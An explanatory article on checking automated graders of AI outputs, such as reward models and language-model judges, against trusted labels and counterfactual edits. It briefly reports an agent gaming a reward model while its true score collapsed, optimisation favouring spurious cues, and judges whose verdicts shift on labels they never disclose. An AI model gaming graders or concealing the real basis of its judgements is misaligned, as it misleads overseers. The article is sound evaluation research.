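# Validating automated graders of AI outputs when the features that drive their scores are unknown

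## What an automated grader is and why its triggers can be unknown

An automated grader is a model or program that assigns a score or verdict to the output of an AI system. Developers rely on graders because testing and training produce more output than people can read. A benchmark may need thousands of verdicts for each new model, and a training run needs a score for every answer the model tries. A grader may report a benchmark result, flag a harmful reply before a user sees it, or supply the reward that a model in training learns to increase. A wrong reward changes the model itself, instead of just misinforming people who read a benchmark result.

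Many graders learn their task from data, and usually nobody can list the features of an output that affect these graders' scores. An overseer who wants to rely on such a grader has to show that it is reliable without knowing what those features are.

### Kinds of grader

The easiest grader to understand is a test script, which runs generated code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The script may check too little (a program that returns the expected values for those inputs will pass), but anyone who reads the script can see what it checks.

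A learned classifier is a neural network that developers train on labelled examples. It gives a probability for each of a few fixed classes, such as "toxic" and "acceptable", and nobody writes down the rule it uses.

A reward model gives each response a number, usually for use in training another model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set out the usual recipe. Annotators see a prompt x with two responses, A and B, and mark the one they prefer. The fitting procedure then adjusts the reward model r until differences between its numbers predict those choices as well as possible:

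P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means that the annotator prefers A about 88% of the time. The formula leaves out the annotators' reasons and uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 on one prompt may not mean the same quality as a score of 3 on another.

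A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict or score, often with written reasons. It may not need fitting to labelled examples, because its user can put the question, the candidate answers and the criteria into a prompt. Some systems combine different kinds of grader. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes a grader for students' short written responses. A language-model judge extracts features from each response, and a regression fitted to human ratings from 1 to 5 turns them into a score.

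### Cues, spurious and otherwise

A cue is a feature of the graded output, or of its context, that moves the grader's score. Many cues are ones the overseer wants the grader to use, such as a correct final answer to an arithmetic problem. A spurious cue, such as an answer's length or its position in a pair, moves the score without bearing on quality. Researchers in educational testing have an older term for spurious cues, "construct-irrelevant factors", where the construct is the ability a test is meant to measure.

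The older term makes clear that a cue is spurious only relative to a purpose. Spelling is a fair criterion in a writing test, but Walsh and Ivan counted it as irrelevant because their test measured skills such as collaboration. Their grader's scores hardly changed until random spelling errors affected more than 30% of the characters. A learned grader therefore doesn't necessarily rely on many spurious cues, but an overseer still has to find out whether a particular grader does.

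### Why the triggers stay hidden

A label records which answer is good but not why, and several rules can fit the same labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates this with a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test picture from the same source could have shown which one the network had learned.

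Geirhos and colleagues call this kind of rule a shortcut. It works on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They also describe a less artificial case, in which a classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a set of preference pairs in which the more accurate answer also tends to be longer.

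*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between training data that push a model towards the wrong rule and data that merely fail to rule it out. The paper's example of the first is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the surgeons' judgement, so the most accurate predictor on those images had to use them. In the second situation, called underspecification, one training procedure can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, and something as arbitrary as the random seed determines which one the developer gets. Underspecification is harder for an overseer to deal with because two graders with the same training data and accuracy may respond to different cues, so an audit of one does not necessarily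 apply to its retrained successor. Eisenstein and colleagues found this problem in reward models, which had nearly equal accuracy on familiar data but gave diverging scores to new outputs.

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast body of text, and some of the reward model's preferences come from that language model rather than from the labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, by scoring every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a reply to a prompt. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Both reward models came from the same developer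 and used the same preference data, so that data cannot explain the difference.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped closing. Roughly 100,000 pairs were enough to mitigate the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but a similar number left a gap between either of these and reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. These tests mostly concern one-word replies and two dimensions of value, so they give little indication of how large the inherited effect is on long answers. They do show that inspecting all the preference data would not have revealed the effect.

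Inspecting the data can also turn up features that the grader doesn't use. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a spurious correlation as a label y and an attribute a for which P(y | a) ≠ P(y), meaning that the label becomes more or less likely when the attribute is present. This formula also covers attributes that legitimately predict the label, so somebody still has to judge relevance. In a standard dataset of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but a classifier trained on that dataset may or may not use the word. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited such features out of the sentences and checked how the predictions changed, they found that the classifier BERT depended on nine of the ten features they examined, and RoBERTa on six.

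An overseer cannot treat a language-model judge's stated reasons as a list of the cues that affect its verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models released in 2024 and 2025 disclosed such cues. They attached invented labels to pairs of answers, for example marking one as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 percentage points, yet its written reasons never mentioned them. Two of the judges often mentioned the dates when comparing factual answers, in 46% and 57% of their reasons, but the labels still shifted their verdicts substantially. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had earlier reported that judges did not mention such labels in their reasons. Each condition involved only 100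 pairs per dataset, and newer judges may do better.

### Clever Hans

The best-known case of an unknown cue is that of Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a Berlin schoolteacher. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated the performances in 1904 and correctly found no trickery, since von Osten was as deceived as his audience.

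The psychologist Oskar Pfungst took over the investigation and, as he reports in *Clever Hans*, alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When shown a number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not.

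By then Pfungst knew that the horse had to see the questioner, but he could not learn from the blinder trials what it saw. He found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned slightly forward. When the taps reached the right number, he unintentionally jerked his head up very slightly, and the horse stopped. People who watched Pfungst work with Hans without knowing about the movement never noticed it.

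Von Osten had a rival theory that Hans heard his unspoken thoughts. When he blocked the horse's hearing, or thought he had, 19 of 20 answers were wrong, compared with none of 28 otherwise. Pfungst repeated the test, got correct answers with the ears covered, and attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Changing one thing at a time had apparently confirmed the wrong cue because von Osten, who ran the test, was also the source of the right one.

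### A grader with a rare flaw

Hans's cue was present in nearly every successful performance. A rare cue lowers measured accuracy far less, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 held-out answers, which neither the grader's builders nor the models it scores have seen. Human experts have labeled 500 good and 500 bad, and these reference labels count as correct. Some cue, perhaps a particular turn of phrase, appears in 10 of the good answers and 10 of the bad ones. The grader passes all 20 of these answers and is right on 90% of the other 980, with the same accuracy on good and bad answers.

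| Answers | Good answers passed | Bad answers failed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 without the cue | 441 of 490 | 441 of 490 | 882 |
| 20 with the cue | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 451 of 500 | 441 of 500 | 892 |

The grader's accuracy is 89.2%, while a grader without the flaw would score 90%. The standard error of an accuracy near 90% on 1,000 answers is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the gap of 0.8 points is smaller than one standard error. The true positive rate (the share of good answers that the grader passes) is 90.2% and the true negative rate (the share of bad answers that it fails) is 88.2%, and neither would cause concern.

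But the sample already contains evidence of the flaw. If the grader had its usual one-in-ten chance of passing each bad answer, independently of the others, it would pass all ten bad answers containing the cue phrase about once in ten billion tries. An overseer who sorted the answers by that phrase would see the flaw at once, but would first have to think of doing so.

How much the flaw matters depends on which outputs the grader scores next. These may differ from the outputs used to check it, a difference called distribution shift. If a fraction p of the new answers has the cue, and good and bad answers remain equally common both with and without it, accuracy becomes 0.9(1 − p) + 0.5p, which is 70% when half the answers have the cue. If every answer had the cue, the grader would pass them all, so its accuracy would equal the share of good answers.

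New users or a new model can cause shift incidentally. Optimisation pressure, the selection or training of outputs for high scores from the grader, causes it systematically because it favours whatever the grader wrongly rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues describe two common forms. In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the flawed grader gave its top score to any answer with the cue, and each sample had a 2% chance of containing it. With 64 samples, the selected answer would contain the cue about 73% of the time (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). Reinforcement learning can go further, since it changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which limits the damage but does not correct the grader's error.

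Researchers have known about this danger for years. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an Atari-playing agent whose score under a fixed reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) still advises developers to watch for outputs with unusually high reward and weak independent support.

### Five views on how to check

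Researchers propose five main ways for an overseer to show that a grader like this one is reliable. Some compare its scores with trusted labels and treat agreement on held-out answers as the main evidence. Others build counterfactual pairs, two versions of one output that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature, and check whether the score changes. Because that method requires someone to name the feature, a third group uses programs to search for cues that nobody has listed. A fourth group attacks the grader, reasoning that the flaws to worry about are those an optimiser can find. A fifth examines the grader's internal activations, hoping to identify what drives the score without guessing from outside. These researchers disagree about whether measured accuracy carries over to new and optimised outputs, what an audit that finds nothing shows, whether the reference labels deserve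 trust, and which uses of a grader the evidence can support.

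## The case for checking the grader against trusted labels

An overseer can measure how often a grader errs without knowing why. The overseer draws a random sample of the outputs that the grader scores, asks experts to label them, and compares their labels with the grader's verdicts. If the grader passes 12% of the bad answers in the sample, it passes roughly 12% of the bad answers in the whole batch, whether the reason is their length, their tone or something nobody has thought of. An unknown cue that is common in the batch will be about as common in the sample, so the measured error rate already includes its effect.

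Testing bodies have long checked human examiners this way. An examination board cannot list the features of an essay that affect an examiner's mark, but it can give several examiners the same essays and measure how much their marks differ. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) draws on a century of such research, which found that two examiners can track essay quality equally well even if one is consistently harsher.

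Checking a grader against a labelled sample doesn't require a person or program to find the cues that drive its scores, as other checks do. It gives the overseer an error rate with a margin of uncertainty. That error rate describes the population of outputs that was sampled and may not hold when the outputs change. Mistakes in the labels also make it less accurate.

### What agreement statistics measure

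The simplest statistic is raw agreement, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines as the share of items on which the grader and the human give the same result. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 95% of a chatbot's replies are acceptable, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches none of the unacceptable replies.

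Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement we would expect if the grader and the expert each kept their usual pass rate but gave verdicts without looking at the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that a grader passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad answers that it fails. The table gives all four statistics for the invented grader with the rare flaw, first on its 1,000 probes and then on a batch in which 95% of answers are good, assuming its TPR and TNR stay the same. The last row shows the grader that passes everything.

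| Grader and batch | Raw agreement | κ | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed grader, 50% good answers | 89.2% | 0.78 | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Flawed grader, 95% good answers | 90.1% | 0.43 | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Passes everything, 95% good answers | 95.0% | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Kappa identifies the useless grader, but it also drops from 0.78 to 0.43 for a grader whose behaviour has not changed. A kappa from one dataset is therefore unreliable for judging the grader on another dataset with a different share of good answers. Kappa also doesn't show whether the grader is too lenient or too strict.

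TPR and TNR avoid both problems if the overseer looks at them together, since a grader can get a perfect score on either one by always giving the same verdict. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends using balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates. But even when both rates are high, individual verdicts can be unreliable. In the batch with 95% good answers, the flawed grader fails 13.7% of answers, and only about a third of those are bad. The rates are also averages over many kinds of answer, so they can hide a rare flaw like this grader's.

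Agreement statistics are especially likely to mislead when the purpose is to compare two systems. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons in which the systems were equally good but the judge was biased, and counted how often a standard test on the judge's scores reported a difference, which should happen 5% of the time. With ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, false findings were most frequent when common agreement statistics were between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because a small systematic bias looks like a clear result when the judge's scores have little random noise. With pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

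Arawjo concludes that researchers should never run such tests on raw judge scores, however high the agreement. The simulations used deliberately severe biases, so the 37% figure doesn't predict what would happen with an ordinary judge. They do show that a comparison can be misleading even when kappa is high.

### Building a set of held-out probes

The statistics above describe the grader's behaviour on its real workload only if the labelled items represent that workload. The core of a probe set should therefore be a random sample of the outputs the grader will score. Answers left over from an older model, or answers that happen to be easy to label, are not adequate substitutes. To compare two models, an overseer should label both models' answers to the same randomly chosen prompts, because Arawjo's corrections for paired comparisons require a human label for each answer in a pair.

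A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can become biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly across the evaluation set. It proposes an extension that lets the judge's error rates differ between regions of the output space. To estimate those rates, the overseer needs extra examples from rare groups, such as replies in a less common language, and must then weight each group by its real share of the outputs.

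Suppose the overseer of the flawed grader suspected the cue phrase, which appears in 2% of answers, and labelled 100 answers that contain it and 900 that do not. The grader would be right on 50 of the first group and 810 of the second, or 86% of the sample. Weighting each group by its share of all answers gives the correct accuracy, 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 90% = 89.2%. The overseer also learns that accuracy is only 50% on answers with the cue. But this works only for groups that somebody can name. For a cue nobody has named, the overseer has to rely on the random part of the sample.

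Labellers should not see the grader's verdict, because seeing it may make them more likely to agree with it, and the comparison would then partly measure the grader against itself. They also should not know which system wrote an answer. In one of Arawjo's worked examples, a developer who hopes a new version is better labels outputs from both versions without knowing which version produced each one.

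The number of trusted labels needed depends on what is being estimated. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per system for a corrected comparison and refuses to report corrected statistics below 15. Estimating error rates takes many more. To estimate a true negative rate (TNR) near 88% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an overseer needs about 440 bad answers. If only 5% of outputs are bad, getting that many takes a random sample of almost 9,000 answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten good answers and ten bad ones, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

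Finally, the probes have to stay secret from the people who build the grader and from the models it scores. A builder who can see them may train on them or read through the disagreements and adjust the grader's prompt. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as cheating, because the grader then fits the labelled items better than the rest, and any correction based on those items underestimates its errors. Builders need a separate labelled set for tuning.

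Hidden probes become a less reliable test as a team reuses them, even if nobody sees the probes themselves. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt, each of them truly 90% accurate, and sees only each version's score on the same 200 probes. Each score has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 94% on average. In practice the versions would make many of the same mistakes, so the winning score would be less inflated, but still too high. Each reported score reveals a little about the probes, and choosing the winner uses that information. An overseer can limit the problem by reporting results rarely and coarsely, and can undo it by replacing used probes with fresh ones. Fresh probes also reflect changes in the outputs.

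### Correcting the pass rate

Once an overseer knows how often a grader errs in each direction, simple algebra removes the effect of those errors from an average. Let θ be the true share of good answers in a batch. The grader passes a good answer with probability TPR and a bad one with probability 1 − TNR, so the pass rate p to expect is

p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR), and solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

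θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. The flawed grader has a TPR of 0.902 and a TNR of 0.882, and it passes 510 of the 1,000 answers. The corrected rate is (0.51 + 0.882 − 1) / (0.902 + 0.882 − 1) = 0.392 / 0.784 = 0.50, which is the true share.

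The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. They would cancel exactly if 54.6% of the answers were good. The raw pass rate is too high below that share and too low above it, so a model with 10% good answers would appear to have 19.6%, and one with 90% would appear to have 82.4%. The measured difference between any two models is 78.4% of the real difference, so a real gain of 10 points looks like 7.8.

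The corrected figure is also uncertain. Suppose the grader scores 9,000 further answers from the same source and again passes 51%. The formula in Lee and colleagues gives a 95% margin of about 2.8 percentage points either way, mostly from uncertainty about TPR and TNR, each estimated on 500 labelled answers. The margin grows as TPR + TNR approaches 1, because the formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1. At exactly 1, the grader passes good and bad answers at the same rate, so no correction is possible.

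The formula solves for the share of good answers in the new batch, so that share may differ from the one in the labelled set. The grader's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) must be the same in both, which is a strong assumption when the new outputs contain more of the features that cause grading errors.

### Prediction-powered inference

The corrected pass rate requires a pass-or-fail verdict and a separate estimate of each error rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that also handles numerical scores and needs no description of how the grader errs.

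The overseer first averages the grader's scores on a large number of unlabelled outputs. Next, the overseer subtracts the grader's score from the expert's for each labelled output and averages the differences to get the grader's mean error. Adding the two averages gives the estimate. For the flawed grader, the average on the 9,000 unlabelled answers is 0.51 (counting a pass as 1). On the labelled answers, the experts' average is 0.50 and the grader's is 0.51, so the mean error is −0.01 and the estimate is 0.51 − 0.01 = 0.50.

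This tolerates an unknown bias because the grader's average enters the sum twice, with opposite signs. If some unlisted cue raises the average score by one point, it adds a point to the first term and, on average, takes a point off the second, leaving only the experts' average. The cancellation requires the labelled outputs to be a random draw from the same pool as the unlabelled ones, but nobody has to know that the cue exists.

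Arawjo illustrates this with synthetic data. A developer changes a feedback tool to write more plainly, which improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens it. The judge favors longer feedback, and this bias roughly cancels the gain. On 60 practice sessions, the judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. A conventional agreement statistic for the judge is 0.83, which is high enough to seem reassuring. With human labels on only 15 sessions per version, prediction-powered inference gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32, so the developer can detect the improvement without suspecting that length affects the scores. Arawjo built the bias into the data, so the example demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often real judges mislead people this badly.

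A poor grader could make the estimate noisier than the labels alone, and a common refinement guards against this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, with g for the grader's score and λ for an adjustable weight:

estimate = λ × (mean of g on unlabelled outputs) + mean of (label − λg) on labelled outputs

Setting λ = 0 uses only the labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the basic version of the formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as the labels alone. For the flawed grader, the best λ is about 0.71, which gives a 95% margin of error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the 1,000 labels alone and 2.8 for the corrected pass rate. In practice the overseer has to estimate λ from the labelled data, which is one reason the method can do worse than human labelling alone when there are very few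 labels.

Both corrections fix averages but don't change individual verdicts. That is enough for a benchmark result, but a filter or a training run uses each verdict separately, and the flawed grader still passes every bad answer that contains the cue it relies on.

### Testing against a safety threshold

Sometimes the overseer must decide whether a model's failure rate is low enough to release it. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses the grader's error rates. The overseer starts by assuming that the model is unacceptable, meaning that its true failure rate is at least some limit α, and certifies it only if the grader's verdicts would be very unlikely under that assumption.

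Feng and colleagues first convert the limit on bad outputs into a limit on outputs that the grader fails. (They call a bad output a "positive", so their rates carry different names.) If exactly a share α of the outputs were bad, the grader would fail a share

α′ = (1 − TPR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × α

The first term comes from good outputs that the grader wrongly fails. The test then lowers this limit by a safety margin that covers three sources of chance variation: the finite number of outputs the grader scored, the error in the TPR estimate, and the error in the TNR estimate.

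For the flawed grader and a limit of 10% bad answers, α′ is 0.098 + 0.784 × 0.10 = 17.6%. With 9,000 graded answers, 500 labelled answers of each kind and a 5% risk of certifying a model that is exactly at the limit, the margin is 2.1 points. To pass, the model must have fewer than about 15.5% of its answers failed by the grader, which in practice requires a true share of bad answers of around 7% or lower. Nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty about TPR, so labelling more good answers would shrink it far more than grading more unlabelled ones.

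Feng and colleagues say that their guarantee against certifying a bad model holds at finite sample sizes, where some statistical guarantees are only approximate. They find that their practical test has much less power than an ideal one that knows TPR and TNR exactly. Their method also has somewhat less power than prediction-powered inference, but it shows the overseer the two error rates, which can be used to choose a better judge. If the judge is poor enough, testing with the small human-labelled set alone works better.

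### How many labels a grader can save

The benefit of a grader in all these methods depends on how closely its scores follow the labels. Arawjo gives a formula for the effective number of labels under prediction-powered inference. With N_lab labelled outputs among N in total, and a correlation ρ between grader and expert, it is

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab / N))

When unlabelled outputs are plentiful, this is close to N_lab / (1 − ρ²). In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label worth about one and a half labels, and a ρ² of 0.2 gave almost no gain. The flawed grader has a ρ² of 0.61, so 1,000 labels and 9,000 unlabelled answers are together worth about 2,240 labels.

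In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) put an upper limit on how many trusted labels a grader can save. According to the subtitle, a language-model judge "won't beat twice the data". The flawed grader appears to break this limit only because its job is easy. Half of the answers it scores are bad, while only about 11% of its verdicts are wrong. At the frontier, the model being tested may be about as capable as any available judge.

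Suppose a share e of a model's answers is bad and the grader's verdict is wrong on the same share of answers. In the most favourable case, the grader catches every bad answer and its only mistakes are failing good ones. Then ρ² is (1 − 2e) / (2 − 2e), and each label used with the grader is worth at most 2(1 − e) labels used alone, which is less than two. With e at 5%, the multiplier is 1.9. If half of the grader's mistakes are instead passing bad answers, the multiplier falls to about 1.3.

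This makes graders less useful for saving expert time in the cases where overseers most want to save it. A corrected estimate is still valid with a mediocre grader, but it needs nearly as many expert labels as an estimate made without a grader.

### Essays and examinations

Three studies from 2026 applied this kind of check to language-model judges marking exam-style work. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then had 12 judges score each of 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays.

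Correlation with human scores is the usual standard for judges, and on the Portuguese essays every judge's correlation fell between 0.47 and 0.56. But the judges' average scores on those essays differed by as much as 219 points. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Correlation can't detect this kind of error because it doesn't change when a judge takes 100 points off every essay. On the English essays, the judges' average marks were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

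The difference matters as soon as there is a pass mark. With a threshold of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, failed 56% of all essays when their human scores were high enough to pass. Sunkavalli tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing why a judge is harsh: have people score a few "anchor" essays, measure how far the judge's scores differ from theirs on average, and subtract that difference from the judge's scores. With 100 anchors, wrongful fails dropped from 56% to 10% of all essays, though wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first ten anchors. Even with 100 anchors, more than a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the threshold, because subtracting a constant cannot fix disagreements about particular essays. Asking the same judge repeatedly made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

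The anchors also caught changes in the judges. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in all of them. The move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, enough to make an unchanged group of students look much worse. Rescoring 20 fixed essays under both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Evidence of a grader's accuracy therefore applies only to the version tested, and providers can withdraw or replace a version at short notice, as happened to one of the judges during the study.

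Sunkavalli added the anchor tests after registering the plan, so they are exploratory. The Portuguese human scores came from essay-correction websites that do not document their markers. The missing documentation makes the zero point of the severity scale uncertain, but not the 219-point spread between judges.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found that six inexpensive judge configurations were almost equally strict when marking answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese examinations. Which answer was being marked explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and which judge marked it explained 0.2%. Six configurations of more capable models gave much the same marks.

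Lin then removed parts of the rubric on 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer, where one existed, hardly changed reliability (0.880 before, 0.888 after, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable). Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. Sunkavalli's judges also had rubrics, but they graded essays, which have no official answer. This may explain much of the contrast between the two studies.

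Judges that agree with one another can all be wrong, and no human marked the answers in Lin's study. Lin instead tested the judges with two kinds of probe whose labels need no expert. Blank answer sheets scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. These results rule out gross failures, but grading such probes is much easier than telling a good answer from a slightly better one. On essays, the judges gave all six AI writers nearly the same score.

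The official answer strongly influences a grader's marks, even when that answer is wrong. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark AI-written answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The average error of the models' combined mark fell from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks when the prompt included the correct solution, but rose to 31.6% when it included a deliberately false one.

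The same study contains the reverse of Sunkavalli's result, a close match in marks with no ability to tell stronger from weaker work. The models marked 55 scripts of short physics essays out of 100, and at first their combined mark was off by 13.4 marks on average. After Yeadon and colleagues added marked examples from across the human range to the prompt, the average error dropped to 3.2 marks, less than half the typical difference between two human markers (6.8). But the correlation between the models' ranking of the scripts and the human ranking was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.28. The models had learned roughly where marks usually fall, and their marks were bunched more tightly than the human markers' were. An overseer who looked only at average error would have preferred the models to a second human examiner.

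This was specific to the essays. The models' rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.84 to 0.91 on physics plots, where the criteria are more concrete, and at 0.61 to 0.69 on university examination questions. The five human markers also hardly agreed with each other on how to rank the essays, with an average correlation of 0.05. The models' low score on the essays might therefore reflect a failure of the models, or there might have been no stable human ranking for them to match.

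## The case for changing one feature at a time

A judge can agree with experts for the wrong reason. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, imagine a set of labelled replies in which 80% of the safe ones contain an apology, as refusals often do. A judge that only detected apologies could agree with most of the labels but fail on replies without apologies. An overseer can test for this by adding an apology to the start of a harmful reply, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the verdict changes.

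Researchers who favour this approach consider a grader reliable if its score stays the same when only irrelevant features change, and changes when quality does. Pfungst's trials with the horse Clever Hans followed the same logic.

### Two tests

An invariance test uses counterfactual pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the blank lines between paragraphs, and both versions should get the same score. A quality-change test makes an answer better or worse, for instance by adding a factual error, and the score should rise or fall accordingly. An overseer needs both tests, because a grader that passes every answer never fails an invariance test.

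Some judges also change their verdicts when nothing in the input has changed. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, allowed for this by comparing two rates:

robustness rate = share of items with the same verdict before and after the edit

consistency rate = share of items with the same verdict on two runs of the original

When Ye and colleagues added a fake citation to one answer in each pair, ChatGPT kept its verdict on 66.2% of pairs, compared with 90.6% when they changed nothing. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 86.5% and 91.5%. The gap between each model's two figures is a rough measure of the edit's effect.

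A high consistency rate by itself does little to show that a judge is accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured one position in a pair. Running these judges again would mostly reproduce the same mistakes.

### The flawed grader under test

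The invented grader's rare flaw lowered its accuracy on the 1,000 labelled answers too little for the overseer to notice. Suppose the overseer takes 100 bad answers without the cue phrase and adds the phrase to each. The grader correctly failed about 90 of them before the edit and passes all 100 after it, so about 90 verdicts flip. As a control, the overseer can add a neutral phrase of the same length to the original answers, which should flip almost no verdicts.

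Even ten edited answers would have been enough to reveal the problem, since about nine would flip. With random sampling, an overseer would have to label about 10,000 answers to find 100 bad ones that contain the phrase, because such answers make up only 1% of the outputs.

The flip rate measures how often the phrase changes the verdict when it is present, so it is not an error rate. The overseer still has to find out how often the phrase appears. Among the original 1,000 answers, the phrase turns about nine correct fails into wrong passes and one wrong fail into a correct pass. The net loss of eight correct verdicts accounts for the whole 0.8-point gap in accuracy between this grader and one without the flaw.

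### The Judge Reliability Harness

Writing such pairs by hand is slow. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program from the RAND Corporation that generates them from an existing benchmark. For most of the paper's tests, GPT-4o mini rewrote each answer, Gemini 3 Pro checked that the new version deserved the intended verdict, and a person could then accept, edit or reject it.

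*Judge Reliability Harness* defines "consistency" as keeping the score stable when an edit preserves the answer's meaning, and "discriminative accuracy" as changing the score correctly when an edit alters that meaning. To test consistency, the program changes the layout (blank lines, extra spaces or indentation), paraphrases the answer, or writes a longer or shorter version. To test discriminative accuracy, it rewrites the answer so that the correct verdict is reversed but the topic and structure stay the same. It also submits unedited copies.

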